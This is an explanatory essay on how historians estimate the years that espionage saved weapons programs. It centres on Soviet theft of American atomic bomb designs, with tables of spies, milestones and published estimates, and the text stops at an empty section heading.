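# How many years espionage saved historical weapons and aerospace programs

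## What it means to say that theft saved years

Technological espionage is the secret taking of another country's designs, equipment or know-how. During the twentieth century it contributed to several of the world's largest weapons programs. Soviet agents passed on papers from the American atomic bomb project, Soviet engineers took apart American bombers and missiles, and a Pakistani metallurgist brought home centrifuge designs from the Netherlands. Officials and historians have often expressed the benefit of a theft as a single figure, such as two or five years saved.

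The years that theft saved are the time between the date a program reached a milestone, such as a first bomb test or a missile's entry into service, and the later date on which it would have reached that milestone without the theft. The first date is on record, but the second is counterfactual and has to be estimated. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway thought it could have had one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American weapon. By that estimate espionage saved two or three years, a figure that is only as reliable as the estimated date.

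Conversion time, a different quantity, is the time from obtaining a design or object to having a working version in service. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The Soviet Union exploded its copy four years later. Those four years measure how long the copying took, but not whether the theft was useful.

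Suppose a state obtains a foreign missile in 1960 and fields its copy in 1965, where "fields" means that trained users have it in service in useful numbers. The conversion time is five years. If the state's own designers would have fielded an equivalent in 1967, the theft saved two years. If they would have done so in 1965, it saved nothing, and if they would have done so in 1964, copying delayed the weapon by a year.

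Real figures for both conversion time and years saved are rare, but the CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984) allows a comparison for chemical plant that the Soviet Union bought legally from the West. The Soviets took 6.7 years to go from the first contract inquiry to the start of production, about twice as long as in the West. Soviet chemical engineers took 15 years to develop new technology at home, so buying the plant saved up to eight years despite the slow conversion. The actual saving was somewhat less, because the 15 years ran to normal-capacity operation and the 6.7 only to first production. Where Soviet industry already made the equipment, *Longer Leadtimes* judges that the domestic version was presumably the quicker choice, in which case the same purchase, with the same conversion time, would have saved nothing.

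Both dates in the subtraction also have to refer to the same milestone. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin describes American forecasters of the late 1940s who kept predicting a Soviet bomb in "five years". Most were vague about whether they meant a working reactor, a first test, a sizable stockpile or a weapon that could reach the American heartland. A claim about years saved can be vague in the same way. A stolen design might bring a first test forward by two years but a stockpile by much less, if fuel is short.

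### The critical path

A large program consists of many tasks, some of which run in parallel. The critical path is the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date, and speeding up any other task does not bring that date forward. Planners of the US Navy's Polaris missile made the idea famous in the late 1950s, when they and their contractors created a network-based scheduling method called PERT. *From Technical Solution to Managerial Transformation* (Chao, 2026) traces the method's history. *How PERT Transformed Project Management*, by the contractor Booz Allen, recounts that a planner sketched the whole program on a tablecloth and saw one line of tasks running from start to finish. In this account, the Navy could meet its deadline if it kept to that line.

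A hypothetical bomb program shows why this matters for theft. Designing the weapon takes six years unaided, and producing the plutonium takes four. Separate teams do the two jobs in parallel, and the bomb is ready when both have finished, so the bomb takes six years. The plutonium sits unused for the last two.

If a bomb program needs six years to design the weapon and four years to produce the plutonium, and does both at once, the bomb is ready in year six. If spies deliver a foreign design that cuts the design work to two years, the plutonium still won't be ready until year four. The theft therefore shortens the design work by four years but the program by only two. If the plutonium also took six years, the theft would save no time.

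If design takes *D* years and producing the plutonium takes *P*, the bomb arrives after max(*D*, *P*) years, the larger of the two. A theft that cuts design time to *D′* saves max(*D*, *P*) − max(*D′*, *P*). The savings from separate thefts therefore cannot simply be added together. Suppose other spies obtain reactor plans that cut the plutonium work from four years to three.

| What the spies obtain | Design work | Plutonium work | Bomb arrives | Years saved |
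|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 years | 4 years | Year 6 | 0 |
| Bomb design only | 2 years | 4 years | Year 4 | 2 |
| Reactor plans only | 6 years | 3 years | Year 6 | 0 |
| Both | 2 years | 3 years | Year 3 | 3 |

Stolen reactor plans might save a program no time by themselves, but save it a year if it already has the bomb design. So when several spies supply information to one project, there may be no single answer to how many years each spy saved.

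Real programs are less rigid than this. Managers who see the design finished early can move engineers to the lagging reactor, so a theft that began off the critical path can still save some time. Or they can use the gain to build a better weapon. Something like that seems to have happened in the Soviet Union, judging by a US government paper on Soviet technology collection that the CIA's deputy director for intelligence sent to outside readers (Gates, 1985, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*). The paper credits Western technology with cutting up to two years from Soviet research projects at an advanced stage and up to five from earlier ones. According to the paper, the basic time for fielding the weapons stayed about the same, but the weapons were more sophisticated.

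### How people arrive at a number

Many estimates start with testimony from participants. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the first Soviet bomb, said that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work and that Soviet scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie relies on this testimony in *Knowing Machines*. Few people were better placed to judge than Khariton, but a scientist has reason to protect his laboratory's credit, just as a retired intelligence officer has reason to emphasize what the agents supplied. Khariton was also describing the amount of work rather than the completion date. His team could repeat every experiment and still finish sooner, because Fuchs's data gave it the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

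Forecasts from the time are an unreliable baseline, although the American ones come close to predictions of an unaided Soviet program because they did not explicitly allow for espionage. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. Compared with the first Soviet test in 1949, his forecast suggests that theft saved 11 to 16 years, but most of that gap comes from his own error. Gordin explains that Groves judged the ruined Soviet economy by normal standards and did not account for Stalin's power to force all of it toward one goal. Other forecasters had institutional interests. The Air Force, whose aircraft would deliver the weapon, favored early dates, and the Navy, perhaps afraid of obsolescence, favored late ones.

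Another approach is to see how long a similar program took without stolen help. A chapter by MacKenzie and Spinardi gives approximate dates that allow this comparison for the first five nuclear powers.

| Country | Development began | First test | Years taken | Began by copying an earlier bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes, from documents |
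| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes, with veterans of Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known attempt |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No known attempt |

Comparing how long countries took to build a bomb does not isolate the time saved by having an existing design, because the programs differed in many other ways. A simple comparison of France with the Soviet Union gives a saving of one year, and comparing France with Britain gives none, although Britain had both the design and people who had worked on it. But Stalin gave his bomb enormous priority, while the British project had fewer resources for making its nuclear fuel, and other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff. All five countries were also producing plutonium or enriched uranium while they designed the weapon, so the dates cannot show how long the design alone would have taken. MacKenzie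 concludes that the record does not support any statement of the form "it takes x years to design a bomb". Dennis also points out, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, that every program after the first, including any that stole nothing, started out knowing that a bomb was possible.

Soviet records avoid some of this guesswork. Defense ministries evaluated what Western technology had saved them, and an annual report passed their totals up to the leadership. The American paper that Gates circulated warned that the savings "may be biased" and that Soviet managers generally inflated such figures to enhance their own role, though it considered these particular totals conservative. The units are a bigger problem. Much of the accounting was in rubles and in years of researchers' labor, and saving a thousand researchers a year each does not produce a missile any sooner unless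 their work was on the critical path. The US government also released the paper to persuade contractors and allies to guard their technology better, which gave it a reason to feature the largest numbers.

The remaining method is reconstruction, in which an analyst lays out the program task by task and asks which tasks the theft shortened. Ord (2022) charted the atomic bomb this way, from acquiring uranium and graphite through building a reactor to developing the implosion design. He graded the steps from "easy", which almost every major power could do in under a year, to "extreme", which took many years of world science or the largest industrial project ever undertaken. This method comes closest to answering the question, but it requires estimating how long work that nobody did would have taken, and even clever people estimate this badly. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director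 of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plan for the laboratory had room for eighteen physicists, their assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. An analyst who similarly underestimates the design work will set too early a date for a bomb built without espionage, and so underestimate how much time the theft saved.

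### What thieves take, and what they need in order to use it

Blueprints, test reports and engineering files are the easiest material to carry, and they give an engineer dimensions, materials and sometimes the reasons behind a choice, but the engineer still has to build the thing. A physical specimen, such as a captured aircraft, proves that the design works and can be measured directly. Producing a copy takes reverse engineering, which means taking the object apart and measuring it to work out how to make it. Soviet engineers did this with Intel's 8080A microprocessor and kept the "80A" in their own part number, KR580IK80A. Even with a specimen, engineers may not learn how the original was produced. For example, they can weigh and measure a casting without learning the furnace temperature.

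A stolen product that already works can be used without being copied. The Soviet Union diverted large numbers of Western machines for making and testing electronics and put them straight onto its production lines. Soviet buyers wanted one American memory-chip tester both as a sample to copy and in volume for their factories. The weights of an AI model, which are the numbers set during training, also count as a finished product, because anyone who has the files and suitable software and chips can run the model.

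Even a working machine takes time to put into use. CIA analysts found that legally imported equipment generally took two to seven years to get from a Soviet buyer's first interest to operation in a factory. Officials contributed to the delay by keeping production managers away from the foreign suppliers, so factories often installed the equipment wrongly.

How fast a state can use stolen technology depends on its absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, laboratories, factories and experience it already has. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) made a similar argument about firms, whose ability to evaluate and use outside knowledge depends largely on their prior related knowledge. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that the growing complexity of weapons has made imitation harder. A state with very little absorptive capacity cannot use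 what it steals, but one with a great deal could often have built the weapon itself before long, so theft saves it fewer years.

Some of the missing experience is tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people gain by practice and documents do not fully record. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the idea, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) gives an example from Iran, where engineers had plenty of information about building centrifuges, yet a significant number of their machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. Technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and at 60,000 revolutions per minute or more, a trace of sweat is enough to wreck the rotor. The engineers found the cause by trial and error and probably lost weeks.

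MacKenzie argues that explicit knowledge can be copied, but tacit knowledge has to be re-created unless experienced people teach it in person. He sees no reason in principle why re-creating it should be easier than creating it was. If so, stolen papers cannot shorten the part of every program that depends on tacit knowledge. His evidence is mixed. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had access to the explicit knowledge of Los Alamos and still failed in its first two tests in 1953, but its designers had deliberately chosen an untried kind of bomb. The first tests of the foreign programs all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie concedes counts against the strong form of his view. Dennis makes the weaker claim that a program without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it.

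## What spies gave the Soviet atomic bomb project

Soviet physicists already knew a good deal about atomic bombs when the first stolen report reached Moscow. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton calculated that a bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. They built on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly. The German invasion in June ended their work. That fall a Soviet agent in London obtained the MAUD report, in which a committee of physicists told the British government that a bomb would need about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 and could be ready in two or three years. *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) describes both calculations. Zeldovich and Khariton had come close to the British figure without any stolen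 material, but they could not have calculated that Britain had decided to build the weapon.

For a year the Soviet leadership did almost nothing with this news. German armies were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police and its foreign intelligence service, doubted his own agents. *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995) quotes a KGB officer who recalled that Beria thought the enemy was trying to lure the Soviet Union into spending huge sums on work with no future. On September 28, 1942, Stalin's war cabinet, the State Defense Committee, finally ordered physicists to resume uranium research and report on whether a bomb was possible.

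### The spies and their deliveries

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had settled in Britain. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) reports that Fuchs joined British nuclear weapons research in 1941, approached the Soviet embassy unprompted and always refused money. He moved to the United States with his group and was working at Los Alamos by the end of 1944. In June 1945 he gave his courier, the chemist Harry Gold, a description of the plutonium bomb. In September he told Gold how fast the Americans were producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and what improved designs they were considering. *The Soviet Program Takes Root* reports that Beria received a detailed plan of the bomb in October. Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 to head theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research center, and continued to supply information into 1949.

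| Spy | Position | Main deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross or Donald Maclean | British officials in London | The MAUD findings, 1941 |
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in Britain, at Los Alamos and at Harwell | The implosion bomb design, plutonium's behavior, uranium separation, American production rates |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | The implosion bomb design, uranium separation |
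| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Part of the plutonium bomb's triggering mechanism |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | Data on the Chalk River reactor, 162 micrograms of uranium-235 |
| Russell McNutt | American engineer | Plant designs for Oak Ridge, the uranium separation site in Tennessee |

Accounts differ on who supplied the first entry. Holloway names Cairncross as the source of the MAUD report, while Shamberg credits Maclean with the London message of September 1941. Both men belonged to the Cambridge Five, a ring of former Cambridge students who spied for Moscow.

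Historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev estimate that spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program. Most of the early material seems to have been about making bomb fuel. In July 1943 Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet project, listed 237 reports from the United States. Shamberg counts 55 on the chemistry of uranium, 61 on two types of reactor, 47 on ways of separating uranium-235, and only 10 on the construction of a uranium bomb.

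### Gun-type and implosion bombs

When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. In a small lump of metal, most of these neutrons escape. Above a certain mass, called the critical mass, enough of them hit other nuclei for the reaction to grow. A bomb has to go from below its critical mass to well above it very quickly, because the heat turns the metal into expanding gas, and the expansion stops the reaction.

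A gun-type bomb, such as the one dropped on Hiroshima, fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. The pieces are critical only when combined.

Plutonium, the other possible fuel, doesn't work in a gun. Reactors make plutonium-239, the kind bombs need, along with a little plutonium-240, whose nuclei sometimes split spontaneously and release neutrons. The pieces in a gun take roughly a thousandth of a second to come together. In that time one of these neutrons can start the chain reaction early, and the bomb blows itself apart with a fraction of its intended force.

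Implosion is much faster. Explosives surround a ball of plutonium that is below its critical mass and squeeze it from all sides within millionths of a second. A neutron travels a shorter distance in denser metal before it hits a nucleus. If the density rises by a factor *k*, this distance shrinks by the same factor, and so does the radius of the smallest ball that can sustain a reaction. The mass of that ball is its density times its volume, so it changes by a factor of *k* × 1/*k*³ = 1/*k*². Doubling the density therefore cuts the critical mass to a quarter. The engineering is difficult because the explosives have to go off together and produce a smooth inward wave, and a neutron source at the center has to start the reaction at the right moment.

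In March 1943 Kurchatov wrote that plutonium could serve in a bomb if it behaved like uranium-235, but he had none to test. His cyclotron, a particle accelerator that could make traces of it, did not start until September 1944. Holloway considers Fuchs's information on plutonium very important because its spontaneous fission was completely new to the Soviet scientists. Fuchs told them about both the problem this caused and the Americans' solution.

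Kurchatov's team worked on both uranium-235 and plutonium, and Holloway thinks the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type uranium bomb if enriched uranium had been available. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235. The rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate the two by a difference in mass of about 1 percent. A reactor can run on natural uranium and turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element.

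Poor ore strengthened the case for a plutonium bomb. The United States and Britain had tried to gain control of the world's high-grade uranium, and in 1947 the Soviet mines in Central Asia got 66 tons of uranium from 176,600 tons of ore, less than 400 grams per ton. Gordin argues that the low-grade ore was adequate for breeding plutonium, but that separating enough uranium-235 for a gun-type bomb would have been slower and more expensive. The separation plant in the Urals also kept breaking down. At first it could enrich uranium to only 75 percent, short of the more than 90 percent the bomb needed. The Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The implosion design was valuable because it suited plutonium, the fuel that the Soviet Union could produce first.

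### How the project used the material

Kurchatov first saw the intelligence in the fall of 1942, including a Russian translation of the MAUD report. He concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought and that very good physicists had written the report. He later told Mikhail Pervukhin, the deputy premier who supervised the project day to day, that the stolen material let his scientists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the work. But he worried that the intelligence could be a fabrication meant to mislead Soviet scientists.

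The intelligence also showed Kurchatov how far behind he was. In a letter to Beria on September 29, 1944, he contrasted an unprecedented concentration of scientific and engineering power abroad with a Soviet effort that "remains completely unsatisfactory". He had just spent a month on 3,000 pages of new material. His own institute, Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow, had employed 74 people that April, 25 of them scientists. Beria took over the project in December, but it stayed small until the Americans destroyed Hiroshima. On August 20, 1945, Stalin put Beria at the head of a Special Committee with almost unlimited powers. A month later the committee set up a bureau under the spymaster Pavel Sudoplatov to translate and process the foreign documents.

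Few scientists knew where the information came from. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* lists several whom Pervukhin allowed Kurchatov to show documents in their own fields: Isaak Kikoin and Lev Artsimovich, who worked on uranium separation; the metallurgist Andrei Bochvar; and Khariton, the bomb's chief designer. Shamberg writes that only Kurchatov, Khariton and a few others knew that the first bomb followed an American model. Both accounts can be right, since someone who had read stolen reports on uranium filters did not necessarily know about the bomb design.

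Kurchatov presented the intelligence to everyone else as his own suggestions for promising research. Colleagues came to admire his scientific intuition, and some believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. The secrecy created extra work because, as Holloway points out, scientists who could not cite the stolen answer had to derive it again. Repeating the work also helped check the intelligence, since a false number from abroad was likely to disagree with a measurement made in Moscow.

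Fuchs and Hall had each described the bomb design, apparently without knowing of the other, which gave the Soviets a further safeguard against deception. To plant a false design, American counterintelligence would have had to control both men and keep their stories consistent. Their agreement could not rule out every mistake in a dimension or a material, but the Americans had also shown, in New Mexico and at Nagasaki, that a bomb of this type worked. Even so, the Soviet weapons laboratory verified the design with a large program of experiments and calculations before adopting it, as Khariton and a colleague, Yuri Smirnov, later described. Shamberg adds that the designers had no information on how to detonate the charge. That is hard to reconcile with the piece of the trigger that Greenglass supplied, unless it never reached them.

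Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov decided to copy the American bomb because they were under pressure to build one quickly. In 1992 he told a Russian newspaper that the first Soviet bomb was a replica of the American one. Holloway thinks it was probably not an exact copy, since exact copying costs more. Using the American design was also safer politically, because Stalin and his aides did not trust Soviet scientists to produce an original that worked, and the scientists feared what would follow a failed test. Veterans of the project said that Beria had a list of each person's decorations for success and punishment for failure, starting with execution. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position.

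### What the Smyth Report gave away

Some of the information Soviet engineers needed was public. On August 11, 1945, five days after Hiroshima, the US government released an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth, partly to make clear what former employees could and could not discuss. The Smyth Report described the scale of the effort, the reactors and the methods of separating uranium, but left out implosion entirely. One of the separation methods it described was gaseous diffusion, in which pumps force uranium gas through thousands of fine filters and the lighter uranium-235 gets through slightly faster.

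Soviet officials had a translation of the Smyth Report by the end of 1945. Shamberg credits the report with their choice of gaseous diffusion as the main way to enrich uranium, but Kurchatov had already worked out from stolen reports in July 1943 that this was the main American method, so the Smyth Report probably confirmed the choice more than it prompted it. Its greater advantage was that anyone could read it. Kurchatov had to hide the intelligence from most of his staff, but thousands of engineers new to the field could use the published account, in Gordin's description, as a primer and a checklist of problems to solve.

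The general route to a bomb was therefore public within days of Hiroshima. Spies supplied the implosion design, the measurements that went with it and the early warning about plutonium. Soviet industry still had to make the equipment itself, and the project had to hold a closed competition among nine institutions for the diffusion filters.

### From laboratory to test

*Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the main steps from archival documents. Its tone is patriotic, but its dates largely agree with Shamberg's, which fill some gaps here.

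| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| February 11, 1943 | The State Defense Committee makes Kurchatov scientific leader of the uranium work |
| April 12, 1943 | The Academy of Sciences founds Laboratory No. 2 |
| September 25, 1944 | The laboratory's cyclotron starts, allowing it to make traces of plutonium |
| August 20, 1945 | Stalin creates the Special Committee under Beria |
| April 9, 1946 | The government founds KB-11, the weapons laboratory at Sarov |
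| December 25, 1946 | F-1, the first experimental reactor, sustains a chain reaction |
| December 1947 | Chemists obtain micrograms of plutonium in solution |
| June 22, 1948 | Reactor A, the first production reactor, reaches full power |
| December 22, 1948 | The plant that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel opens |
| April 14, 1949 | Metallurgists produce the first piece of plutonium metal, weighing 8.7 grams |
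| Early August 1949 | The plutonium hemispheres for the bomb are ready |
| August 29, 1949 | The bomb explodes on a tower at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan |

F-1 alone took about 45 tons of uranium, much of it captured in Germany, and 400 tons of graphite. By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites, more than 600,000 people were working for the project in some way. About half were prospecting for or mining uranium, and another 200,000 worked in construction.

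The test came surprisingly early to American officials, but it was late by the Soviet government's own schedule. A decree of June 1946 had called for experimental bombs by September 1, 1947. In February 1948 the government conceded that the work had met unforeseen scientific and engineering difficulties, and moved the date to March 1, 1949. The project missed that deadline too. Reactor A had broken down repeatedly and was shut for major repairs from January 1949 until late March. Metallurgists finished the plutonium parts only weeks before the test.

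## How many years espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb

Without spies, the first Soviet test would have come one to three years later, according to most estimates. These are judgments rather than calculations, and several came from people who had a reason to prefer a high or a low figure.

### American estimates from 1950 and 1951

In November 1950, the year a British court jailed Fuchs, Gordon Dean said that Fuchs's spying had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. Dean chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb program from the Army. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950), he told an American magazine that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". The newspaper did not report how Dean reached his estimate.

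Five months later, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published a longer assessment, *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), which put the combined gain from four spies at 18 months "as a minimum". The committee's staff based this partly on their view that the American program would have been at least 18 months further along by 1951 if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets had learned by the end of 1945. They thought much of the gain came from avoiding mistakes. The Americans had not known which way of enriching uranium would work best, so they built three plants using three processes, and after the war they relied almost entirely on gaseous diffusion. Fuchs had worked on gaseous diffusion, so the Soviets could go straight to it.

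Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued every path to enriching uranium rather than going straight to one. A shortcut in enrichment also couldn't have brought the 1949 test forward much, because that bomb used plutonium.

The committee also counted Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born reactor physicist who had worked in Canada and disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in September 1950. It ranked him second only to Fuchs, while admitting that he might have passed on nothing before he left. Anything he took with him arrived a year after the first Soviet test, so it cannot have brought the test forward. The 18 months make more sense as an estimate for the whole Soviet program and its readiness for war in 1951 than for the date of the first test.

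The committee had some reason to make the wartime losses look large. It stressed in its foreword that no spy was known to have breached American defenses since mid-1946, when Congress passed the law that created both the committee and Dean's commission. The blame therefore fell on the wartime Army and on the British, who had vouched for Fuchs. The committee's figure of eighteen months is the midpoint of Dean's range, so it may not have been independent of his estimate.

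William Laurence, a *New York Times* science writer who had reported on the Manhattan Project from the inside, gave a much larger estimate. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reprinted his remark that Fuchs's former associates at Los Alamos thought Fuchs had brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least a year. Laurence himself believed it was at least three years and possibly as many as ten. Gordin recounts that in November 1948 Laurence had predicted the American monopoly would last about four more years. The Soviet test came a little over three years earlier than he had predicted, and he may have attributed that whole error to Fuchs.

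Western officials at the time could not check any of this against Soviet records. When members of Parliament asked the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, about the affair in June 1951, he replied that his government could only imagine what atomic knowledge the Soviet Union had, "because we cannot know" (Hansard, 1951).

### What Soviet participants said

The physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to the Soviet military in 1942 to urge work on a bomb, and he was the last scientist to leave the test tower in 1949. In January 1989 he told a British interviewer that the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most". A few months later, on camera in Moscow, he said eighteen months or two years. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) recounts both conversations. Flerov stressed that Soviet scientists still had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium. He also thought the secret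 police were claiming far too much of the credit, which gave him a motive to keep his estimate low. More seriously, he had never seen any of the stolen material, so although he knew how long the rest of the work had taken, he could only guess at what the intelligence had contributed.

Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, had seen the stolen drawings and gave a higher figure. At 89, he told Higgins in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, "It brought forward our explosion by two or three years." This is compatible with his testimony that Fuchs's material spared his team little experimental work.

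Khariton's figure deserves some weight because crediting the spies went against his interest. He gave the interview partly out of anger at former KGB officers who boasted that spies were the fathers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. *The Khariton version*, which he wrote with Smirnov at around the same time, defends the physicists' role in the first bomb against the claim that intelligence officers were responsible for it. However, he was recalling events from more than forty years earlier, and he had come to revere Fuchs, whom he called a great man.

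### What historians have concluded

Holloway's estimate that an unaided Soviet bomb would have come in 1951 or 1952 is probably the best informed. It implies a saving of 16 to 40 months, counting from the first test to January 1951 and December 1952, which is a wider range than the usual "two or three years". Carnegie Quarterly's summary of his book calls 1951 or 1952 "the best estimates", but also says he believed the stolen secrets saved "months or even years". In his 2018 interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he said only that the Soviets would have gone "more slowly" without intelligence.

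Gordin is more skeptical in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009). He points to the work of checking, rechecking and adapting the stolen data, and leaves open whether the Soviets saved any time. He grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty".

The table below applies each figure to the first test, to show when an unaided bomb would have been ready.

| Who made the estimate | When | Years saved | Implied date of an unaided test |
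|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean | 1950 | 1 to 2 | August 1950 to August 1951 |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | 1951 | At least 1.5 | February 1951 or later |
| William Laurence | By 1951 | 3 to 10 | August 1952 to August 1959 |
| Georgy Flerov | 1989 | 1 to 2 | August 1950 to August 1951 |
| Yuli Khariton | About 1993 | 2 to 3 | August 1951 to August 1952 |
| David Holloway | 1994 | 1.3 to 3.3 | 1951 or 1952 |
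| Michael Gordin | 2009 | Possibly none | Possibly August 1949 |

Most of these ranges overlap, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Holloway interviewed both Khariton and Flerov for his book, so his judgment may partly reflect theirs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) gave a figure of about two years, attributing it only to "some estimates".

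Historians have kept finding more spies, but these discoveries don't necessarily mean that espionage saved more years. In 2019 they identified Oscar Seborer, an Army technician at Los Alamos, and the *New York Times* reported that his espionage had been crucial to how quickly the Soviets copied the bomb. After reviewing the laboratory's records, Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, considers his contribution supplementary and Fuchs's decisive. Seborer's group had worked on the circuit that set off all the bomb's detonators at once, but nothing shows what he passed on, and he would have known very little about plutonium or weapons physics. Carr doesn't estimate how many years either man saved.

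In 1946 Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos, and Frederick Seitz made a forecast that provides a baseline independent of anyone's memory. They considered what various countries would need to build a bomb, including scientific talent, industrial ability and uranium, and concluded that it would take five years, or until 1951. Since they made no allowance for espionage, their date implies that spies saved the Soviet Union about two years. The CIA's forecast of September 1948, also among those Gordin collected, gave mid-1953 as the probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one, which would imply a saving of anywhere from less than a year to nearly four years. Bethe and Seitz at least reasoned from the tasks involved, but they could not have known how much of the Soviet economy Stalin would commit to the bomb, so their five years may have been too long even for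 a program without spies.

### Could copying have saved no time at all?

Some physicists in Moscow opposed copying the American design in 1945. Khariton told Higgins that he and his colleagues were already working on their own design when the American drawings arrived, and were reluctant to abandon it. Pyotr Kapitsa, perhaps the most eminent Soviet physicist, argued against imitation in a letter to Stalin that November. "We forget that the American way is very long and expensive," he complained. If the Soviet design would have been ready by the summer of 1949, copying the American one saved no time.

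Checking one finished design is normally quicker than finding a design that works, so Gordin's point about the labor of checking is weaker than it first appears. Soviet scientists repeated the American calculations to make sure the drawings were not a trap. Without the drawings, they would have had to do similar calculations for their own design and for the arrangements they tried and rejected.

A stolen design that has already worked also saves time on average, because it removes most of the risk of a failed first test. Suppose an unaided design has a one-in-three chance of failing that test, and a failure delays the program by 18 months while the designers find the fault and collect more plutonium. The designers lose no time if the test succeeds, but the average delay is a third of 18 months, or six months.

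A failed test in 1949 would have wasted scarce plutonium. Khariton said that the first bomb used 6.5 kilograms, and he suggested that the shortage left the Soviet Union with no bombs between that test and its second, in 1951. So even if Gordin is right that a lucky team without help from spies would have finished just as early, espionage protected the program against bad luck.

### Design or plutonium

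The wait for plutonium, rather than the design, set the date of the 1949 test, because the bomb's plutonium parts were ready only weeks before it. Gordin lists the uranium shortage, run-down heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy as what most slowed the Soviet program. Carr calls producing bomb fuel arguably the hardest part of making an atomic bomb.

This limits how much time the theft of the design can have saved. It brought the test forward only by however long after August 1949 Soviet designers would have needed to finish a bomb design on their own. Their own 1945 design might not have worked with real plutonium. Without Fuchs, they would have had to make plutonium in a reactor and measure it before learning that its spontaneous fission rules out a gun-type bomb. They had micrograms of reactor plutonium in December 1947.

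American physicists had the same surprise. Los Alamos gave up its plutonium gun in July 1944 and tested an implosion bomb in July 1945. If Soviet designers had turned to implosion at the start of 1948 and matched that pace, they would have finished in early 1949 and had to wait for the plutonium, so the stolen design would have saved no time. Taking two years would have delayed the bomb by about six months, and taking three by about a year and a half. The slower cases seem more likely, because Los Alamos had an extraordinary concentration of talent and some of its staff had been studying implosion since 1943. But Soviet designers would have known from Nagasaki that a plutonium bomb was possible.

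Even if Soviet scientists had failed to make implosion work, they could have built a gun-type uranium bomb, which doesn't need it. The Soviet Union obtained its first highly enriched uranium in 1951 and would have needed more time to collect enough for a weapon, which suggests a test in 1951 or 1952. The enrichment work drew on information from Fuchs, so a program with no spies might have been slower. But without a plutonium bomb in prospect, the government would also have put more people and money into enrichment. Either way, the implosion design alone probably didn't save much more than three years.

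Espionage also encouraged the Soviet leadership to start early, in 1942 and 1943, and an early start could help with plutonium as well as design. However, *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov 2000) describes the project as still "in the cradle" by 1945. It had produced its first kilogram of uranium metal only in the fall of 1944, and in May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria were asking for just 400 more people for the main laboratory, including support staff. The wartime work gave Kurchatov a trained team, which must have saved some months, but he did not yet have enough uranium to build a reactor. That changed with the mobilization after Hiroshima, which Stalin would have learned about without espionage.

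### Captured German uranium

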